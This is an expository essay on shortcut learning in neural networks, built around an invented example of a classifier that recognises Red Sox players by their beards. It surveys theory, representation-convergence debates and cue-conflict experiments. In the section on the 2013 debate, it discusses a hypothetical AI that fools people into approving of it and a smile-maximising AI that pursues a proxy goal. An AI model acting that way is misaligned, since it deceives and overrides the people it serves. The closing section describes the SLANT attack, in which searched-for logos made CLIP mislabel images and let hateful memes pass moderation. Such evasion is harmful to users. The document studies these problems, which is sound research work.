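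Availability and predictivity aren't fully separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a cue's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label.

In the baseball example, the logo and the beard are almost equally accurate on their own, so availability could decide which one a network uses more. A cap logo covers few pixels in a full-length photograph, and the network has to pick out the shape of a letter. A beard is a dark patch of rough texture in a predictable place, and in a close-up it may cover more of the picture than the logo. A network could therefore plausibly use the beard more than the logo, although the stadium wall would cover more area than either. Nobody has run the comparison.

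### How an early cue can block a later one

An easy cue can also stop the network from learning a harder one later. The corrections to the weights shrink as *p* approaches 1, so once the network confidently labels a photograph by its beards, that photograph barely changes the weights, including those that would have detected the logo.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a network with two layers of weights. In their data, the correct label depends on whether two on/off values differ, so neither value predicts the label on its own. A third value, the shortcut, agrees with the label most of the time. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If the shortcut is nearly always right, learning it then suppresses learning of the real rule. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples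 where the shortcut works and zero on those where it misleads, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the rule if the shortcut were absent.

In simulations where the shortcut was less reliable, enough errors remained for the network to learn the real rule as well. It kept the shortcut, and the two ended up in separate groups of units. For this case, LaBonte and Muthukumar have a proof only for an idealised single unit.

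The choice of opponents therefore matters. With the invented numbers above, the beard disagrees with the label in 25% of the photographs, so using the logo can correct many errors. Suppose instead that the other photographs all show 2013 Yankees, 1% of whom have beards. The beard then disagrees with the label in about 10% of photographs, the same rate as in a simulation by LaBonte and Muthukumar in which the real rule stayed suppressed throughout. The parallel is loose, since reading a logo is not much like comparing two switches, but a training set of only Boston and New York players would be a poor one for teaching a network to recognise logos.

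### Equal scores from different cues

The data and the type of network often don't determine which cue a network relies on. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined training procedures that can produce several networks with equivalent scores on held-back data but different behaviour under other conditions. This is called underspecification, because the data and the objective leave open which solution the network ends up with. According to *A 6 or a 9?* (2025), changing the random seed, which sets things such as the starting weights, can be enough to produce the difference.

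In the baseball example, the logo rule scores 74.5% and the beard rule 75%, a difference few engineers would care about. But the two rules give different answers on about 40% of the photographs, and after the players shave, the logo rule still scores 74.5% while the beard rule drops to 40%. The training loss would differ between these two rules, because a logo justifies much more confidence than a beard. If two cues always appeared together, the loss would be the same whichever one the network used.

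Such alternatives exist in real data. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) used METABRIC, a collection of gene data from breast cancer patients. Its method produced three high-performing networks whose most important genes did not overlap with those from ten ordinary training runs. The method deliberately searches for such differences, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them.

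Different models can fit the same data equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) tries to find the smallest test that would distinguish two such models. For the Red Sox, photographs of shaven players with readable logos and bearded strangers without logos would be enough to distinguish a model that relies on the logo from one that relies on beards.

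### Would more data solve the problem?

One could reply that these problems come from small or narrow datasets. A network trained on millions of photographs from many seasons would see shaven Red Sox and bearded Yankees, and would learn to rely on the logo. This argument is reasonable, and theory supports it under some conditions.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied models that receive a core feature, such as a boat, and a spurious one, such as the blue background behind it. The label depends only on the core feature and random noise. They proved that plain linear regression learns almost no dependence on the background when there are far more examples than input variables, because the background adds no information about the label once the boat is known.

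The result stops holding when engineers add regularisation, a penalty on large weights that often improves accuracy on new data. In the cases that Bombari and Mondelli analysed, choosing the penalty that gives the best test score makes the model rely partly on the background, and a slightly larger penalty would increase that reliance. They also showed that a model with many more parameters than examples can behave as if it had such a penalty even when nobody has added one. In their experiments, small neural networks trained on images of coloured digits and of boats and trucks still relied on the spurious feature with almost no penalty.

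The Red Sox example fails an earlier condition because half of the Red Sox photographs have no readable logo, and in those the beard provides information that the logo can't. Even with a billion photographs from 2013, the best predictor would still give a photograph with no readable logo a 0.57 probability of showing the Red Sox if there is a beard and 0.13 if there isn't.

More data could even strengthen the shortcut. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use a result from Bayesian statistics in which the favoured solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

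*n* × loss + *c* × log(*n*)

where *n* is the number of examples and *c* measures the solution's complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, but its *c* is lower by 10. The formula favours the simple solution until there are about 9,000 examples, and then the more accurate one. If their losses are equal, however, the simple solution stays ahead, and its lead grows with *n*. A shortcut that never fails in the training data would therefore become more entrenched as the data grow. And in the baseball example, using the beard as well as the logo gives a lower loss than using the logo alone, so a larger *n* favours adding the beard. Whether ordinary training follows this Bayesian rule is a hypothesis, though Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments in which the theory has been a useful guide.

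Varying the training data is more promising than adding more of it, but the data has to vary in the right way. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear model with data from several environments, such as different seasons or places. In this model, if the link between the spurious cue and the label is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the stable features. If the link varies in enough different ways, learning them becomes possible. The number of examples needed then falls with the square of the variation, so doubling the variation cuts it to a quarter, and a few very different environments can help more than many similar ones.

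Adding a second season to the baseball example shows this. If the collection contains equal numbers of photographs from before and after the shave, 45% of the Red Sox players have beards, against 30% of the others. When no logo is readable, the probability of Red Sox is 0.43 with a beard and 0.28 without. Both are below one half, so the best predictor answers "Red Sox" only when it finds a logo. Beards still affect its confidence a little, but they no longer change its answers. Adding a million photographs of tennis and ice hockey would also have made the collection more varied, but it would not have stopped beards from changing the answers.

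Results from Zhou and colleagues are consistent with this. With ordinary training on the bird pictures, accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classified least accurately was 68% in a low-diversity setting and 84% in a high-diversity one. On a set of celebrity faces, the equivalent figure rose from 76% to 89%. But on these two datasets the high-diversity setting also removed the shared bias that made the shortcut useful, so the gains can't be attributed to variety alone.

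Combining sources can also create shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) explains how this happens with robot recordings, and the same reasoning applies to photographs. Suppose one archive contains only Red Sox players, all photographed at night, and another contains only Yankees, all photographed in sunshine. Neither team nor lighting varies within an archive, but once the archives are combined, the lighting predicts the team perfectly. For two sources with no overlap, the paper gives the strength of this link as 4/(*C* + 4), where *C* is the total variation of the two properties inside the two sources, in bits. With no variation, the strength is 1, meaning a perfect link. If each property varies within each source as much as a coin toss, *C* is 4 and the strength falls to one half. Overlap between the sources also helps. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust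 Robot Generalization* (2025) gives an upper limit on the link that falls towards zero as the sources share more of their contents.

Even the right data may not be enough, because the network still has to find the stable cue in them. Zhou and colleagues constructed cases where an exhaustive search would find this cue from a moderate number of examples but, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume, no fast algorithm could do so reliably. In simulations with many misleading cues, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. These are worst cases, and the same paper describes easier ones, such as those where a cue's correlation with the label visibly changes between environments. Beards before and after the shave would be an easy case if somebody had kept the two seasons' photographs separate.

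## Arguments over whether machine and human categories converge

A classifier that only has to name teams can succeed by recognising beards. A system that has to predict many different things might have to learn better categories, perhaps the ones people already use. Yudkowsky, Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued about this possibility in the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy transcribed.

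### The 2013 dispute

Yudkowsky called a category natural if a system would form it while trying to predict how much a fourth thing will resemble three it has already seen. If the system groups things badly, its predictions fail, and the failures push it towards a better grouping. He called this "reality bites back". A system that grouped ballplayers by beard to predict who would play home games in Boston the following April would be wrong often enough to need a different grouping. Yudkowsky therefore expected a capable system to learn many human categories without being taught them.

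He didn't expect this for categories that depend on values. His example was whether Terri Schiavo was a person. Schiavo was a Florida woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep feeding her. Two doctors could agree on every fact about her brain and on everything that would happen to her next, and still disagree about whether she was a person. Neither answer would make a system's predictions about her body wrong, so prediction errors couldn't correct its answer.

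Steinhardt replied that a system would form these categories anyway, because it would need them to predict what people do, such as go to court over who counts as a person. He worried instead that a system could know exactly whom people regard as a person without that knowledge affecting its actions.

Yudkowsky agreed that such a system would have a category for what people approve of, but thought it would include every way of fooling them into approving. Steinhardt thought a good predictor would separate the causes of approval, since careful thought, an emotional appeal and a machine interfering with someone's brain work differently. A person's actual desires would then be one category among perhaps a thousand, with nothing to mark it as special.

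Yudkowsky doubted even that. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and anyone trying to help them might ask what they would want without this quirk. A system whose only goal is to manipulate people does not need the answer, because it has to predict their actual behaviour, which includes the quirk.

Amodei thought the distinction between a fulfilled life and a crack addict's might be natural after all, because what goes on in the two people's brains seemed to him very different. Yudkowsky answered that a system could model both people down to their dopamine neurons, and predict both, without sorting lives into fulfilled and unfulfilled. Amodei accepted that any category based on short-term brain states would include artificially induced pleasure. But he suggested that a category covering a longer stretch of life might be natural, and that a system dealing with people for years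 might need it. Yudkowsky asked why it would, but Steinhardt changed the subject before anyone answered.

Language models have since borne out the first half of Steinhardt's reply. They can explain both sides of the Schiavo case, which they could hardly do without representing the dispute in some form. But we can't infer from this which side, if either, guides what they do.

"Red Sox" is mostly a natural category in Yudkowsky's sense, because somebody who knows a player's team can predict his home ballpark, his opponents and his shirt. But some questions about baseball are value-laden. When the Brooklyn Dodgers moved to Los Angeles after the 1957 season, the club survived as a business, but a fan in Brooklyn could still deny that it was the same team. A good predictor has to account for this disagreement but doesn't have to take a side.

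### Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has been trying since about 2020 to work out mathematically which categories a learner acquires without being taught them. He starts from abstraction, which means discarding most of the information about a thing and keeping what helps predict its effects elsewhere. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction but not how each hair moves, because noise wipes out the hairs' effects before they reach the mouse.

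Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that little information about most things stays relevant at a distance, so a wide range of learners, including people and neural networks, will find the same summaries. The learner's goals matter less than one might think, because a person and a bird watching a cat from a distance may have different goals, but neither can use details about its individual hairs.

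His telephone theorem, named after the children's game, concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Information about the first variable can't increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it has to level off. Far enough along, the remaining information passes from one variable to the next almost perfectly, and the rest has been lost. For example, the final score of a baseball game is passed from the field to the scoreboard, the newspaper and the almanac, but the position of the shortstop's feet is not. In 2013, the information that Red Sox players had beards was also passed on.

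Wentworth later described the same information as redundant, meaning that many separate parts of a system contain it. The speed of a turning gear is redundant because we can estimate it from any patch of the gear. In general, we can find redundant information by replacing one part at a time with a random draw from whatever the other parts make likely. Anything about the original system that we can still recover after many rounds of this must have been stored in more than one place.

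He also proposed looking for the smallest hidden variable that makes the parts independent once we know its value. The invented photographs in the previous section have a variable like this. A readable logo and a beard appear together in about 20% of the photographs, against the 14% we would expect if they were unrelated. Once we know whether the player belongs to the Red Sox, the connection disappears. So a learner that never saw a label could still explain which cues go together by introducing a variable like the team. Many hidden variables could explain the connection between just two cues, but further cues, such as the ballpark and the opponent, would narrow the choice.

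Under Wentworth's hypothesis, the beards could still be a natural abstraction. Facial hair is redundant across the players in photographs from 2013, since seeing eight bearded men in a dugout is good evidence that the ninth has a beard too. Which abstractions are natural therefore depends on the data. Wentworth accepts this, and gives the example of people who have no category for snow because they have never seen it, but who learn one from very few examples when they travel somewhere cold.

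John Maxwell distinguished two versions of the idea that human and machine categories converge. In the "unique" version, people and machines converge on a single set of abstractions. In the "useful" version, the set of available abstractions is limited, but different learners may use different ones. The unnamed ball paths that helped a network tell basketball teams apart are a problem for the unique version, while the useful version can include them in the set. This makes the useful version more plausible but also harder to test, unless somebody can say how large the set is.

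Wentworth has assigned a probability of at least 85% to the claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He is less sure about human values themselves, because they differ so much between cultures. Yudkowsky drew a fairly similar distinction in 2013.

### The critique and Wentworth's response

Three researchers who wrote out full proofs of some of Wentworth's theorems published a long critique in 2023. One complaint was that his results measure information regardless of how a system stores it. Suppose one system stores a message and another stores a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly unscramble. Both hold the same information, so they are equivalent under the theorems, but neither system could use the other's version. If machine categories matched ours only in this sense, the match would be of no practical help.

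Another complaint was that redundancy depends on how we divide up the system. For example, if two particles are always on the same side of a line, each particle's position tells us something about the other's, so the two positions contain redundant information. That redundancy can vanish if we instead describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, and physicists use both descriptions.

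The critics also pointed out that the theorems concern infinite distances, while most useful categories work at moderate ones. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it, even though it doesn't matter to anyone in another galaxy. The theorems also do not show that the surviving summary is small, which is a large part of what the hypothesis claims. Wentworth treats the hypothesis as something to test by experiment, but three years of work had produced no major experiment.

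Wentworth agreed with much of this. He said he was already working on storage and on finite distances, and that he had overstated what one theorem showed. He disagreed about dividing up the system, because physical causes act locally and he thinks this strongly favours some divisions over others. One critic remained sceptical, since a midpoint seems a reasonable thing to measure. Wentworth mentioned some small experiments with networks that read handwritten digits, and said he was trying to find the right theory quickly rather than build a case to satisfy outsiders.

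So the mathematics gives a reason to expect some convergence, without showing how much. The alternative is to compare trained systems directly.

### Do different networks learn the same things?

Chris Olah, who has led research on the internals of networks at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues for universality, the claim that vision networks with different designs, trained on different pictures, develop the same features and connect them with similar weights. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he compares the networks to animals with similar anatomies. Some of the simpler features also resemble what neuroscientists have found in brains.

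The evidence for convergence is strongest in the early layers, which detect features such as edges and curves. Olah found that the early layers of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, looked much like those of other vision networks. Its last layers, however, were unlike anything he had seen. One unit responded to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow", and the words "lemon" and "banana". Another responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Other vision networks had units for types of object, but none this abstract.

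A baseball team would have to be represented in the later layers, where the networks differ more. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda also found evidence against universality in general. They trained small networks on a family of mathematical tasks, and the networks learned different representations even when they had the same design and saw the training examples in the same order.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

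In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues went further and proposed that networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text are converging on the same model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, which correspond here to pictures and captions.

Huh and colleagues compared networks by which items each one represents as similar, because the units in two networks don't correspond. Suppose we have 1,024 captioned photographs from Wikipedia, one of which shows a Red Sox pitcher. We list the ten photographs that the vision network represents most similarly to that one, and the ten captions that the language model represents most similarly to the pitcher's caption. If three of the listed photographs have their captions on the second list, the score for this item is 0.3. The final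 score is the average over all the items. It would be about 0.01 for two unrelated networks and 1 for two networks whose lists always matched.

Better language models had representations more similar to those of the vision networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Among 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks represented pictures more similarly to each other.

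"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect convergence. Each extra task a network has to perform rules out some representations, and larger networks are more likely to find the best of those that remain. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. But this tendency can also lead a network to a shortcut, as the experiments with digits pasted above vehicles showed. If two networks both rely on beards to recognise the Red Sox, they have converged with each other but not with us.

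They also proved a result for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. There, networks that learn which observations occur together end up with the same measure of similarity between *a* and *b*, apart from a constant:

log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*)) ]

Pointwise mutual information compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. For the logo and the beard in the invented photographs, it is log(0.2015/0.1403), or about 0.36. The proof of convergence fails when pictures and text contain different information, as they usually do. For example, Huh and colleagues note that no photograph shows the belief in freedom of speech.

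### Challenges to the Platonic hypothesis

Much of the later work is about how to measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. With a fixed number of examples, wider layers match better by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance, with 144 pairs for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks.

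To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that pictures and captions no longer matched, and counted only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared for measures that compare the overall layout of the data. It remained for measures of which items are neighbours, but not for measures of the distances between them. They named this weaker form of convergence after Aristotle, Plato's student.

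*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questioned the evidence from nearest neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 items, two networks may share a nearest neighbour simply because the collection contains no closer match. When the collection was enlarged to 15 million items, the score for one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on large collections, so collection size alone doesn't explain the fall. Agreement between pictures and text stayed steady when the list of neighbours grew with the collection, at 1% of all items. The two networks' groupings therefore match at the level of broad categories but differ in the details.

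In one of their illustrations, the vision network matches a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, and the language model matches the caption with one about the same model of car. Something similar could easily happen with a photograph of a Red Sox pitcher in mid-throw. A vision network might match it with a Yankee in mid-throw, while a language model matched its caption with one about a Red Sox catcher. Both matches would involve baseball, but only the language model's would involve the same team.

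Longer captions helped, but only up to around 100 to 250 words. The trend with better language models was also weaker than Huh and colleagues had expected. Among newer models, it did not continue on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but it partly continued on two tests closer to predicting the next word.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) partly defended the original idea. It argued that Gröger and colleagues had compared two things at once, because their local measure depended on which items are related, while their global measures also depended on exact distances. The paper introduced a global measure that does not compare distances. For each model, the method links all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that the two networks share. This agreement survived the correction for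 chance and generally grew with model size, but it weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match.

Some of the disagreement is about what would count as convergence. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that four studies applied different criteria to the same models and reached conflicting conclusions. Huh and colleagues' theory implies that the distances between representations should match across models, but their main measure ignores those distances. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share a structure of meanings but rejects the appeal to an underlying reality. It argues that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it.

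Landau and Keren point out that the disjunction problem also applies here. A network that tracked the team and one that tracked beards could score as very similar if they were compared only on photographs from 2013.

This evidence suggests that networks trained on different kinds of data share broad categories such as "baseball", and perhaps many of the relations between them. It is much less certain that they share categories for individual teams.

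### When a team is worth representing

These arguments lead to different predictions for the two kinds of model in the Red Sox example. A model trained on text and images has to predict that "Fenway" often follows "Red Sox", that a certain cap appears above captions about Boston, and that a newly traded player will appear in a different shirt. Suppose twenty such things go together. A model could store a separate link for every pair, which takes 190 links, or connect each one to a single representation of the team, which takes 20. The single representation also lets the model use new facts, so that once it learns a player has joined the team, it can predict his ballpark and his cap without having seen him in either.

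That is a strong reason for a model to represent the team, and CLIP's Spider-Man unit shows that training on images and captions can connect pictures of a thing to its name. But a large model might not represent the team, because it has enough capacity to store 190 links instead.

A classifier trained only on labels has much less need to represent the team. It only has to produce one word per picture, and it can do that by adding up the evidence from the caps, the ballpark and the beards without representing why they go together. Huh and colleagues exempt such systems from their argument, which covers only networks that do many tasks, because a network with a single purpose may do better with shortcuts. They also found that CLIP's representations matched those of language models less closely after further training to classify images into a fixed list of labels. Representing the team would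 be more useful if the Red Sox classifier were also trained to predict the ballpark, the opponent and the next day's line-up.

### Ontology mismatch

In AI alignment research, a system's "ontology" is the set of objects and categories it uses to model the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when those categories don't translate into the ones people use. The mismatch matters most when people give the system a goal, because they state the goal in their own categories.

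Suppose the club installs a camera at the clubhouse door and sets the system to admit Red Sox players. If the system's nearest category is "bearded man in his twenties or thirties", it will admit strangers who fit that description, and in the spring it will lock out the half of the team without beards.

An AI could have the right category and still pursue the wrong goal. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that can make people happy only by making them smile. Once it can produce smiles directly, it covers everything with smiley faces. He insisted that this AI understood the difference between happiness and a smile all along, and that the programmers had misunderstood which of the two it was pursuing. If machine and human categories converge, the right category exists inside the system, but engineers still have to find it and attach the goal to it.

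If machine and human categories don't converge, someone has to translate between them, which Yudkowsky expected to be hard. People understand each other partly because they have similar brains and grew up with a common language. He thought an AI might need five pages to explain one of its goals, because it would first have to explain all the concepts in it. Steinhardt asked why concepts have to be transparent if we can ask the system what it expects to happen and judge that. This works for the clubhouse door, where we can check who gets in, but less well for plans whose results we can't check, or can't understand when the system describes them.

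Charlie Steiner has raised another difficulty, that there may be too many natural categories that are nearly the same. "Red Sox player" could mean a man under contract to the club, a man on the current roster or a man wearing the uniform. All three categories are useful for prediction, and they pick out the same people in almost every photograph. They differ on an injured pitcher or a player traded that morning, and a system could have attached its goal to any of them.

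Some critics object to the whole idea of translating an ontology because it seems to assume that a system first converts its input into a list of objects and then reasons about the list. In symbols, output = *R*(*O*(*x*)), where *O* turns the picture *x* into objects and *R* does the reasoning. People may feel that they think this way, but it is not clear that they do, and there is less reason to expect it of a network. Each layer of an image network transforms the output of the previous one until a label comes out, and there is no obvious layer at which seeing stops and reasoning starts. Or we might be able to divide the network at many different layers and get a different ontology each time, with no way to choose between them.

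Defenders have replied that the worry is about future systems that plan and act, which may be more orderly than an image classifier. Another reply is that even a sensor that switches a voltage when a room gets bright has a very simple ontology, because it divides the world into light and dark. In that sense every classifier has an ontology, but it need not include anything we could translate into "Red Sox".

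Wentworth replies that an ontology is mostly a matter of how a system divides its model of the world into parts. That suggests a more useful test than looking for a list of objects, which is to tell a model that the Red Sox have moved to another city. If it represents the team as one part, its predictions about the ballpark, the schedule and the local newspapers should all change together. If it has only separate associations, some predictions will change and others will still place the team in Boston.

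## Experiments that set one visual cue against another

An image classifier accepts only pictures, so an experimenter cannot tell it that the Red Sox have moved to another city, but can change the pictures. In a cue-conflict test, a photograph might show a bearded man in a Yankees cap, so that the beard points to the Red Sox and the cap to the Yankees. The network's answer shows which cue carried more weight.

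### Eight versions of each photograph

Nobody seems to have run such a test on the Red Sox, but it is easy to design. An experimenter takes 100 photographs of Red Sox players from 2013 and 100 of Yankees, and edits each one into eight versions. These cover every combination of beard or no beard, Red Sox or Yankees logo, and Fenway Park or another ballpark, and everything else in the picture stays the same. The experimenter then records how strongly the network favours "Boston Red Sox" over "New York Yankees" in each version. A convenient score is

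log( *p*(Red Sox) / *p*(Yankees) )

which is positive when the network favours Boston, negative when it favours New York, and zero when it gives both the same probability. Suppose the average scores are these invented ones:

| Logo | Ballpark | With beard | Without beard | Effect of the beard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Sox | Fenway | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Red Sox | Other | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Yankees | Fenway | 1 | −2 | 3 |
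| Yankees | Other | −2 | −3 | 1 |

The effect of a cue is the average of the four scores with it minus the average of the four without it. For the beard, that is 1.5 − (−0.5), or 2. Fenway Park also has an effect of 2, and changing the Yankees logo to a Red Sox one has an effect of 4.

Two cues interact if the effect of one depends on the other. Here the beard adds 3 at Fenway but only 1 elsewhere. This might happen if most of the bearded players in the training photographs were playing at home. The beard has the same effect with either logo, so the beard and the logo don't interact.

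The logo has the largest average effect, but the beard and the ballpark together outweigh it. A bearded man in a Yankees cap at Fenway scores 1, which means that Boston gets about 73% of the probability that the network divides between the two teams. The averages alone would be misleading, because they suggest that the network recognises the team by its logo.

Whether cues interact can also depend on the scale used to measure their effects. In the earlier invented example with logos and beards, the cues appear to interact strongly when measured in probability, since a beard raised the best predictor's probability of "Red Sox" by 6 percentage points when a logo was readable and by 44 points when none was. On the logarithmic scale, the beard adds 2.23 in both cases, because the predictor adds up two independent pieces of evidence. The increases in probability differ because a probability near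 1 has little room to rise.

Using photographs of both teams makes it possible to check whether the network relies on any other cues. Within each of the eight versions, all the photographs show the same combination of beard, logo and ballpark, whichever team the player belonged to. If the network is still more likely to answer "Boston" for the photographs of Boston players, it must be using something the editor left unchanged, which could be the players' faces or a pattern nobody has thought of.

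The editing can also become a cue. A digitally shaved chin may look unusually smooth, so the experimenter should edit every version, if necessary by removing a player's own beard and putting it back.

### Texture against shape

The best-known cue-conflict test set texture against shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed these to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then picked one of 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither cue. Of people's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The figure was 22.1% for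 ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and between 17% and 43% for the other three networks. All four networks had correctly classified the original cat and the original elephant skin.

The preference for texture comes largely from the training data. A network given only patches 9 pixels wide still had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, so a network can do fairly well on them without using an object's overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time when the two conflicted. The same kind of network can therefore learn to favour either cue, depending on its training data.

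Later researchers have questioned whether the original test measured what it seemed to. A network may prefer texture when two cues conflict and still depend more on shape in ordinary photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the repainting covered the background as well as the object, so texture filled more of the picture. They also note that people answered by clicking on icons showing the objects' outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the objection about the background. It found that removing background texture raised networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

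Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed out the texture, but only 28% when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shapes such as an eye or a wheel. People kept 76% after the same shuffling, and a ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62%. The comparison between texture and shape isn't quite fair, because the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape in a picture by the researchers' own measures, while smoothing almost the same as that used in the test left about half of the texture.

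In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to how the original test is scored. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they allowed networks to choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, 4% of the answers to the repainted images matched the shape and 21% matched the texture, so most answers matched neither. They also made clearer pictures that isolated one cue at a time. On these, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost even, compared with 0.77 on the repainted images.

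The same problems could affect the Red Sox test. If the experimenter reported only how often the network chose the beard's team over the logo's, we couldn't tell whether it was good at recognising either cue. The network should also be free to choose any of the thirty teams, because its choice between Boston and New York means little if it would otherwise have labelled the photograph "Baltimore Orioles". The beard and the logo should be about equally easy to see, because comparing a huge logo with a faint beard would mostly test the effect of size.

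Vision-language models follow shape more often than the older networks did. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues showed a range of these models the repainted images with a multiple-choice question. The models chose the shape between 52.9% and 73.8% of the time. Training with language seems to contribute to this. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that such training moved image networks from texture towards shape on another set of conflicting images. In the tests by Burgert and colleagues, models trained on both images and text also came closest to people.

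The wording of the question can also affect which cue a vision-language model relies on. By changing the prompt, Gavrikov and colleagues moved the shape score to as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. A model might therefore rely on the beard when asked which team a player belongs to, but on the logo when the question mentions caps. A classifier takes no question, so its eight scores are easier to interpret.

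### Players' race in the basketball class

The closest real parallel to the beards comes from ImageNet's "basketball" class, which Stock and Cisse (2017) examined in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*. About 55% of the training photographs showed at least one white person, and about 53% showed at least one black person, so the class was fairly balanced.

To find out which photographs the network treated as typical, the researchers made small changes to the pixels, in steps designed to change its answer. They called a photograph a prototype if the network still answered "basketball" after ten steps, and a criticism if its answer changed after one. In the selection they inspected, about 78% of the prototypes showed at least one black person and 44% showed at least one white person. About 20% of the criticisms showed at least one black person and 90% showed at least one white person.

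They also collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet that differed mainly in the people's skin colour. The network labelled every photograph of a black person "basketball" and gave the other photographs different labels.

Stock and Cisse say it is unclear why a balanced class produced this result, but suggest that black people may appear less often in ImageNet's other classes. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 5% of the photographs in the other classes show a black person and 40% show a white person. A black person is then more than ten times as likely to appear in a basketball photograph as in a photograph from another class, but a white person is only about 1.4 times as likely to. Training would reward the network for using this difference. As with the beards, the strength of such a shortcut depends on the photographs in the other classes, so an engineer can't find it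 by checking only one class.

The researchers chose the pairs themselves and used unedited photographs, so the two pictures in a pair could also have differed in clothing, pose or background. An edited set like the eight versions would rule that out. Skin colour was not the network's only cue. When the researchers ranked the regions of one basketball photograph by importance, the top ones included the player's jersey as well as his skin.

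The study still makes the beard explanation much more plausible. A network trained on ordinary photographs appears to have used race to recognise basketball, even though race doesn't make a photograph a picture of basketball any more than a beard makes it a picture of the Red Sox. Stock and Cisse also found that the network often labelled pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball".

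### A logo can be a shortcut too

Although the logo has so far been the sensible cue and the beard the suspicious one, a network can also rely on a logo that has nothing to do with the correct answer. In *SLANT*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024) extracted about 87,000 logos from a collection of captioned web images and searched for ones that would change a model's answers. For example, to find logos that made the model answer "traffic light", they pasted each logo into the top left corner of a set of photographs and counted how often the model gave that answer. They kept the 50 most effective logos and discarded any that showed a traffic light.

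One remaining logo, that of a migrant education programme, made CLIP label a parking meter "traffic light", probably because of the logo's colours. An Adidas logo on a photograph of a person made a model classify the person as greedy. When the researchers put effective logos in all four corners of photographs of faces, CLIP chose the negative word from pairs such as "criminal" and "innocent" almost every time. The logos also affected LLaVA, a vision-language model that uses CLIP to process pictures. Other logos made moderation systems built on CLIP classify hateful memes as harmless.

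Randomly chosen logos had little effect. The researchers found the harmful ones by testing tens of thousands, so the study shows that an attacker could find such logos, but not that an ordinary advertisement is likely to change a model's answer. Some of the effects may come from writing in the logos, since CLIP can identify an object by a word written on it instead of by the object itself.

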